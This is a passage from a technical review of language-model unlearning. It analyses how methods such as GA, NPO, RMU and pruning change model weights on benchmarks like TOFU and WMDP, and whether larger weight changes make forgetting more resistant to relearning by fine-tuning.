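Adam affects GA as well. As GA's gradients grow, plain gradient descent would take larger and larger steps, but Adam keeps the step size near the learning rate. This removes much of the reason to expect GA to move the weights much further than NPO does. It would narrow the gap between the two methods, but it doesn't explain why NPO would move the weights further than GA.

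Another difference is that NPO has a retain term in OpenUnlearning and GA does not. The retain gradient can keep the weights moving when the forget gradient fades. But GradDiff also has a retain term, and its norm was smaller than GA's at every size on both models, so this cannot be the whole explanation either. NPO's gradients may also have pointed in a more consistent direction, so that its steps cancelled each other less. Running NPO and GA with and without a retain term, under AdamW and under plain gradient descent, would separate these possibilities.

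### Settings with measured and expected effects

Chen and colleagues' runs show how the update norm changes with forget-set size, model size and the presence of a retain term. For the other settings, we can give only the expected direction of change, because the papers that describe them report no update norms.

| Setting | Values in use | Effect on the update norm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set size, with fixed epochs | 40 to 400 pairs on TOFU | Increases | Measured |
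| Model size | 1B and 3B | Increases | Measured |
| Adding a retain term to GA | With or without | 13% to 41% smaller | Measured |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning | Increases | Expected |
| Number of epochs | 2 to 10 | Increases | Expected |
| Weight of the retain term | 0 to 12 | Probably decreases | Expected |
| NPO's β | 0.05 to 0.5 | Decreases | Expected |
| RMU's steering coefficient | 1 to 100 | Increases | Expected |
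| RMU's layer | 6, 11 or 16 of 16 | Depends on which weights train | Expected |

**Learning rate.** The usual rate on TOFU is 10⁻⁵, but some studies use lower or higher rates. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses 2 × 10⁻⁶ for GA and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for NPO when it trains all the weights, and 10⁻⁴ for LoRA. Dorna and colleagues tried rates up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. On MUSE, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses 10⁻⁵ for ten epochs. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses 3 × 10⁻⁶ for two epochs on the MUSE news articles, a tenth of its rate on TOFU. For RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses 10⁻⁵ to train all the weights of Llama-2-7B.

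The Adam limit on how far the weights can move depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so the schedule and the number of steps matter as much as the peak rate. Over the same number of steps, a constant rate gives twice the sum of one that rises linearly from zero to the same peak and then falls linearly back to zero. Halving the batch size, as *Confess What You Know* does with a batch of 16, doubles the number of steps per epoch.

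Together, these choices can make a large difference. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) runs SimNPO and GradDiff on TOFU for up to 400 steps, with a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ after a short warm-up. Over a full-length run, the learning rates add up to 7.8 × 10⁻³, more than twelve times the sum in the OpenUnlearning run above. RMU runs at half that learning rate, so the limit on how far each weight can move is also half as high, which would bias a comparison of the methods' norms.

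Tuning can cause the same problem. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by its combined score for forgetting and utility, so the chosen learning rates may differ by a factor of five. A difference in norm between two tuned models may therefore come from the learning rate rather than the loss. Dividing each norm by its Adam limit would make the comparison fairer.

When a model has to forget several sets of data in turn, the updates can accumulate. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* found that most methods removed too much by the second or third task if the learning rate stayed constant, so it halves the learning rate after each task. If the tasks are equally long, the learning rates summed over all steps of three tasks come to 1.75 times the first task's sum, instead of three times. The total stays below twice the first task's sum no matter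 how many tasks follow.

**Retain term.** GradDiff adds a retain term to GA. Its update norm was 13% smaller than GA's with the 1% forget set on both models. With the 10% set, it was 41% smaller on the 1B model and 38% smaller on the 3B model. The retain gradient seems to cancel part of the movement, and more of it in longer runs. It cancels little at the start because the original model already fits the retain set well.

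Raising the weight of the retain term should strengthen this effect, up to a point. Under Adam, only the balance between the two losses matters, since multiplying both by the same number changes almost nothing. A very high weight turns the run into ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, which also changes the model's parameters, so the norm may not keep falling. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight from 0 to 5 for NPO on the 10% forget set. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality improved up to a weight of about 2 and then declined. They used weights of 5 and 12 to forget 50% and 90% of TOFU.

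**NPO's β.** A higher $\beta$ makes NPO slow down sooner. Its factor reaches one half when $r^\beta = 1/3$:

| β | How much less probable the answer must become |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 times |
| 0.1 | 59,000 times |
| 0.05 | 3.5 billion times |

These numbers are less extreme than they look, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. For an answer of 50 tokens, a 20% fall in the probability of each token makes the whole answer about 70,000 times less probable. At $\beta = 0.1$, NPO may therefore start to slow down fairly early in a TOFU run. Adam and the retain term could both weaken the effect of this slowdown on the norm.

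**RMU's steering coefficient.** A larger steering coefficient $c$ increases the initial gradient, but Adam largely cancels this increase. The activations on forget text also have to move further, so the weights should keep moving in the same direction for longer. Dorna and colleagues tried coefficients of 1, 10 and 100. Chen and colleagues also varied the coefficient but reported only forgetting and utility for those runs. Coefficients from different papers are comparable only if the random direction $u$ has the same length in each.

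Steering at a later layer raises the Adam limit only if it allows more layers to change. In their tuning runs, Dorna and colleagues trained only the steering layer and the two before it, so steering at layer 6, 11 or 16 of Llama-3.2-1B trains the same number of weights, about 182 million. With the default schedule and the 10% forget set, the Adam limit is 8.4 in all three cases, compared with 22 for training the whole model. The actual norms could still differ, because a layer near the output may need larger or smaller changes to move its activations equally far.

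**Model size.** Adam's limit on how far a single weight can move doesn't depend on model size, so the limit on the norm of the whole update grows with $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of weights. From the 1B to the 3B model, the update norms for GA and GradDiff grew roughly in that proportion, by a factor of about 1.6, with all three forget sets.

NPO's norm grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9 and RMU's by 2.4 to 3.1. NPO's factor was largest with the 1% set, where the run had 10 to 20 steps. In that run, NPO's norm on the 3B model was 1.032, or 18% to 36% of the Adam limit, compared with 10% to 20% for GA. The 3B model's weights therefore seem to have moved more consistently in one direction under NPO than under GA from early in the run. Saving the model after each of the first steps would show whether the gap between NPO and GA appears immediately or only after their losses begin to differ.

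## Does a larger weight change mean more durable forgetting?

Brief fine-tuning often restores knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. One explanation is that unlearning leaves the weights so close to the original weights that a little training leads back to them. If so, a larger update norm should mean slower relearning. The main support for this idea comes from image classifiers. Evidence from language models is mixed, and the most direct test so far mostly contradicts the idea.

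### Distance and relearning in image classifiers

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 photos of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. They then tried to make it forget 500 atypical photos of airplanes, chosen because a model usually gets such photos wrong unless it has trained on them. A model retrained without the 500 photos classified about half of them correctly, so the target for unlearning was 50% accuracy on them.

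Several methods reached this target. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each unlearned model for ten epochs on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten photos. For methods such as SCRUB, which changes the model's predictions on the forget set, accuracy on the forgotten photos rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at about 50%.

The methods that failed this test had moved the weights only a short way. Methods that moved them further generally resisted relearning better. (The paper plots the L2 distances on a logarithmic scale but prints no values.) Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed three methods to separate the unlearned model from the original:

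- *Weight Distortion* adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. For 11 million weights, the noise alone has a norm of about 66.
- *Weight Dist Reg* fine-tunes on the retain set with an extra term that rewards distance from the original weights.
- *Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning* (CBFT) raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and the current weights, while it keeps the loss on the retain set low for the current model.

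Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved the weights furthest and resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. The next table compares Weight Distortion with *Catastrophic Forgetting*, an older method that fine-tunes on the retain set while gradually shrinking the weights.

| Method | Unlearning epochs | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Test accuracy after relearning |
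|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8% | 61.4% | 89.9% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight Distortion was nearly as resistant after one epoch as after a hundred, so the noise seems to account for most of its resistance. The method also lowered test accuracy by about three points. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, across methods, the most resistant ones had the lowest test accuracy.

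The pattern was less clear in other set-ups. On Imagenette, a set of larger photos, SCRUB had hardly forgotten anything before relearning. Its forget accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.4% after relearning, while Weight Distortion's rose from 74.0% to 78.9%. On ResNet-34, a larger classifier, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable when the researchers reused the settings from ResNet-18. They ran each experiment only once.

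### Two supporting results from language models

The detoxification method REPO moved the weights further than NPO and DPO did, and it also resisted relearning better. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* fine-tuned each unlearned model on just ten toxic examples, then scored each model's continuations with an automated tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The table shows the average scores for GPT-2 Medium on the kind of prompts used in training and on prompts from another dataset. The original model scored 0.281 on the first set and 0.513 on the second. The "share undone" is the share of the toxicity reduction that relearning reversed.

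| Method | Training-type prompts, before and after relearning | Share undone | Other prompts, before and after relearning | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.116, 0.169 | 32% | 0.206, 0.294 | 29% |
| NPO | 0.143, 0.202 | 43% | 0.230, 0.377 | 52% |
| DPO | 0.144, 0.200 | 41% | 0.224, 0.357 | 46% |

On Gemma 2B, relearning undid 15% to 20% of REPO's reduction in toxicity and 25% to 37% of DPO's. NPO can't be compared there because it left the model more toxic than before on the training-type prompts.

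These results are consistent with the distance hypothesis but do not isolate the effect of distance, because REPO also used a higher learning rate than NPO and changed activations mainly in late layers and at the toxic words themselves. The paper attributes the resistance to these precise, deep changes rather than to the size of the update. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples hardly raised toxicity for any of the three methods, so the striking recovery from retain data in the image classifiers did not occur here.

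Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether fine-tuning could bring back forgotten information at different stages of unlearning. They used gradient ascent to make the small language model Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned it on questions about these authors that left out certain book titles. They also made Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter, then fine-tuned it on passages that never mention Hermione Granger. The models produced the missing title or name in more than 70% of cases after brief unlearning, and less often after more unlearning.

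More steps usually move the weights further, so this also fits the distance hypothesis. But Hu and colleagues identified the checkpoints by training stage and did not relate recovery to weight distance. Long runs of gradient ascent also tend to destroy a model's general ability, and that damage alone may keep it from producing a title. Comparing the checkpoints fairly would require their utility scores.

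Hu and colleagues also report that unlearning with LoRA is easier to reverse than unlearning that trains all the weights. They suggest this is because LoRA modifies only a small fraction of the parameters, but a LoRA update generally changes every entry of the matrices it adapts. The difference is also not clear in their scores for hazardous knowledge, which range from 1 to 10. After LoRA unlearning with gradient ascent, relearning raised the score from 1.67 to 5.2, compared with 5.92 for the original model. In an example with full fine-tuning, the score rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

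### The update norm as a predictor on TOFU

Chen and colleagues tested the distance hypothesis on 30 working TOFU models from five methods. They attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the forget and retain sets together, the strongest of their three attacks. They then computed the rank correlation between the rise in extraction strength and each of two scores taken before the attack, the update norm and FRAG. FRAG measures whether the update falls on weights that matter more for the forget set. A good predictor of durability should have a correlation near −1.

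The table gives their results and a recalculation from the scores they list for each run. The last row is also a recalculation and covers only the three fine-tuning methods.

| Models | Update norm | FRAG, as reported | FRAG, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.60 |
| 24, without Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP) | −0.10 | −0.74 | −0.30 |
| 18, only GradDiff, NPO and RMU | +0.38 | – | +0.09 |

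The norm of the weight change predicts recovery poorly. Most of the −0.36 correlation comes from FRP, whose updates have very large norms and are hard to reverse. Without FRP, the correlation almost disappears, and on the 3B model it changes sign, from −0.17 to +0.13.

The evidence for FRAG is weaker than reported. Recalculating from the listed scores reproduces the norm's correlations to two decimals, but not FRAG's. Rounding cannot explain the gap. Many fine-tuned models share a FRAG score of 0.003%, but no ordering of these ties brings the correlation without FRP below −0.38. Chen and colleagues may have used a different version of the score for this comparison. By either calculation, FRAG does better than the norm, but it mainly separates pruning from fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it distinguishes only coarsely between fine-tuning methods, and the recalculated correlation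 of 0.09 suggests it does not rank them at all.

Among the fine-tuned models, those with larger updates tended to recover more. This could just reflect the size of the forget set, because larger forget sets led to both larger updates and more recovery. Comparing GradDiff, NPO and RMU within each combination of model size and forget set removes this effect. The correlation is then negative in three of the six groups and positive in the other three. With only three methods in each group, this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to choose a fine-tuning method by the norm of its update.

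The individual runs also vary a lot. On the 1B model with the 10% forget set, fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised one RMU model's extraction strength from 0.056 to 0.291, but raised that of another RMU model with different settings only from 0.035 to 0.039. With one run per combination, a difference between two methods may be partly due to their settings.

### Equal norms with different recovery

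RMU and NPO moved the weights about equally far on TOFU, but RMU's forgetting was much easier to undo. The table shows averages over the three forget sets.

| Model and method | Update norm | Extraction strength after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, NPO | 0.748 | 0.126 | 0.331 |
| 1B, RMU | 0.769 | 0.105 | 0.742 |
| 3B, NPO | 1.506 | 0.082 | 0.281 |
| 3B, RMU | 1.488 | 0.054 | 0.755 |

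RMU had also forgotten slightly more before the attack, so the difference does not come from weaker forgetting at the start.

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison at much larger norms, comparing FRP with Selective Pruning, which removes whole neurons instead of single weights, on the 1B model and the 10% forget set.

| Method and share pruned | Update norm | Utility | Extraction strength after unlearning | Rise after relearning |
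|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Pruning, 2.5% | 86.3 | 0.539 | 0.274 | 0.173 |
| FRP, 1.5% | 89.1 | 0.483 | 0.090 | 0.079 |
| Selective Pruning, 5% | 120.1 | 0.499 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| FRP, 4% | 122.8 | 0.366 | 0.054 | 0.049 |

At nearly equal norms, FRP recovered less than half as much. FRP also damaged utility more in both pairs, but the comparison of FRP at 1.5% with Selective Pruning at 5% largely rules out a stronger intervention as the explanation. Their utility is almost the same, yet FRP recovered about half as much with a 26% smaller norm. Durability therefore evidently depends on which weights a method removes as well as on how far it moves the model.

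Within a single method, however, the norm can indicate how strongly the method was applied. When Chen and colleagues pruned more weights with FRP, nearly tripling the norm, fine-tuning on the retain set raised extraction strength by 0.026 instead of 0.055. Utility fell from 0.544 to 0.143 over the same range, so a developer could not simply keep pruning until the forgetting lasts.

FRP reduces utility even at its standard setting. With the 10% forget set, the 1B model's utility was 0.408 after FRP, compared with 0.593 for the retrained model. FRP also slows relearning but does not prevent it. After ten epochs on the forget and retain sets, extraction strength reached 0.752 for FRP, 0.820 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU. The retrained model reached 0.365, because ten epochs also teach the facts to a model that never knew them.

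### Large updates without forgetting, and models too damaged to recover

Random noise can change the weights a lot without making the model forget anything. When Chen and colleagues added noise to Qwen2.5-14B, the stronger noise moved the weights almost as far as FRP did. They then fine-tuned both models on retain data.

| Model | Update norm | Security questions, before and after fine-tuning | MMLU before fine-tuning |
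|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 58.3%, 58.1% | 78.8% |
| Noise | 403.8 | 56.2%, 53.5% | 74.0% |
| FRP | 443.4 | 42.9%, 41.7% | 66.8% |

Accuracy on the security questions did not rise after fine-tuning in either case. The noisy model had forgotten almost nothing, so it had almost nothing to recover, yet by this test alone its forgetting looks at least as durable as the pruned model's. A study of durability therefore has to report the level of forgetting as well as the change after relearning.

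Collapse can also make a large weight change look like durable forgetting. On Zephyr-7B, the models unlearned with GA, NPO and GradDiff had much larger weight-change norms than the RMU model. After the fine-tuning attack, they stayed near 25% on the security questions, while RMU's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 42.4%, almost back to the original level. But the three models with large updates had collapsed and were still guessing on MMLU after the attack, so their low security scores are not strong support for the distance hypothesis.

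Collapse does not always protect against relearning. GA had ruined the 1B model on TOFU's 10% forget set, but a relearning attack of one epoch on the forget and retain sets brought its utility back to 0.601. The attack also recovered much of the forgotten text, raising extraction strength from 0.033 to 0.486.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found the same problem with a different measure. They estimated how sensitive the loss on a text is to each weight by squaring its gradient, and compared these sensitivities before and after unlearning. For Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, they fine-tuned 11 unlearned models and recorded how much accuracy returned:

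- Three models whose sensitivities had barely changed regained less than one percentage point. They had hardly forgotten anything.
- Five models with large changes on the forget data but small ones on general text regained 6 to 30 points.
- Three models with large changes on general text regained at most about one point, because they had collapsed.

Across all 11 models, a larger change on the forget data went with more recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Under the distance hypothesis, we would expect less recovery, but the change measured here is sensitivity, which is not the same as distance. Part of the correlation comes from the three models that had nothing to recover. Ataee and Triantafillou warn against treating a large change as proof of durable removal.

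### The straight line between the two models

Distance may matter because it takes the model into a different region of low loss, from which fine-tuning cannot easily return. Researchers test this by mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u = \theta_0 + t\,\Delta$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the model moves in a straight line from the original to the unlearned weights, and $t$ is the share of the distance covered. If the loss rises to a peak in between, there is a *barrier* between the two models, which otherwise have *linear mode connectivity*.

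In their image classifiers, Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between the original and the retrained model. They also found one for methods that partly resisted relearning, such as Catastrophic Forgetting, but not for SCRUB. CBFT created a larger barrier than the other methods they compared without moving the weights far, but it resisted relearning less well than the two methods that increased distance. They concluded that distance was a more reliable sign of resistance than a barrier. CBFT did well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, so the ranking may depend on the task.

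On TOFU, measuring barriers gave almost no information about how durable the forgetting was. Chen and colleagues measured a barrier of exactly zero for all 42 models they unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or FRP, including some of the easiest models to restore and some of the hardest. Only Selective Pruning produced barriers, from 0.076 to 0.387, but its forgetting was less durable than FRP's.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, tested models along the same line on MUSE and other benchmarks to see where forgetting happens. The models behaved almost like the original for much of the way, and then strong forgetting set in over a short stretch, so forgetting is not proportional to distance along the line. Word-for-word reproduction of the forget set usually declined before the ability to answer questions about it.

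The threshold may come partly from how the outputs are scored. When a model always picks its most probable next token, its output stays the same until another token overtakes the right one, even if the right one has been steadily losing probability. Plotting the log-probability of the forget answers against $t$ would show whether it changes just as suddenly. Training also did not follow the straight line.

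Cheng and Amiri report another result that is hard to explain by distance. They joined two models unlearned with NPO by a path of low loss, took three models from along the path and averaged their weights with those of the two endpoints. The averaged model resisted relearning on WMDP's security questions better than ordinary NPO did. Averaging tends to shorten an update. If two updates have equal length and a cosine of $c$, their average has a length of

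$$\left\|\frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{2}\right\| = \|\Delta_1\|\,\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

If two updates have equal length and a cosine of 0.5 between them, their average is 13% shorter than either. If the path was nearly straight, the more durable model was therefore closer to the original. But the path may have curved away from the original, and Cheng and Amiri don't report norms. They attribute the resistance to a flatter loss around the averaged weights.

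### Cause, symptom or confound

A large weight change is not enough to make forgetting last, as the noise experiment shows. Some rescalings can also move a transformer's weights any distance without changing its outputs or removing anything.

Durable forgetting does not require a very large weight change either. With TOFU's 10% forget set, the retrained 1B model was 3.26 from the original, and its extraction strength rose by only 0.010 after the fine-tuning attack. FRP's update was 34 times as long, but its extraction strength rose by 0.059. The retrained model never learned the forget set, so there was no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to restore.

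One likely reason distance worked so well in the image classifiers is that the resistant methods replaced much of what the model had learned and then rebuilt it from the retain set. A common rule for initializing a network draws each weight with a variance of $2/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. In ResNet-18's largest layers, $d$ is 4,608, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.02. Weight Distortion's noise was therefore about as large as weights typically are before training. By comparison, the GA update that ruined the 1B model on TOFU was less than 0.6% of the length of the original weight vector.

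*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes this idea further by repeatedly mixing the current weights with freshly drawn random ones. Enough repetitions would turn the model back into an untrained one. Durable forgetting is unsurprising at that point, but it comes from erasing what the weights encode, which also causes the large weight change.

Rebuilding is feasible for a small classifier. Siddiqui and colleagues had all the other training photos and ran 100 epochs of unlearning, or about 39,000 steps if each epoch covered the whole retain set. A typical run on TOFU's 10% forget set has about 125 steps, and its retain set contains only facts about invented authors, so the run could not restore everything a language model learned in pretraining. The classifiers' forgetting also survived quantization until the models collapsed at about 8 bits, so classifiers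 and language models may differ in other ways too.

For language models, the evidence fits a more limited role for distance. Within a single method, a larger weight change often means a stronger intervention, which may be harder to reverse but also does more damage. Across methods, the norm also reflects which weights changed, how many changed and whether the model collapsed. When a comparison includes collapsed models, the collapse can account for the entire apparent link between distance and durability.

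No published experiment seems to vary distance alone in an unlearned language model. An experiment could do this by adding random noise of different sizes to copies of a single NPO model, then fine-tuning each copy on general text and retain data until all have the same utility. A control copy would get the same fine-tuning without noise. If the noisier copies relearned more slowly from the same level of forgetting, then either distance or the overwriting that produces it would have a causal effect. Adding the same amount of noise only to weights that matter little for the forget set would help distinguish the effect of distance from that of overwriting.
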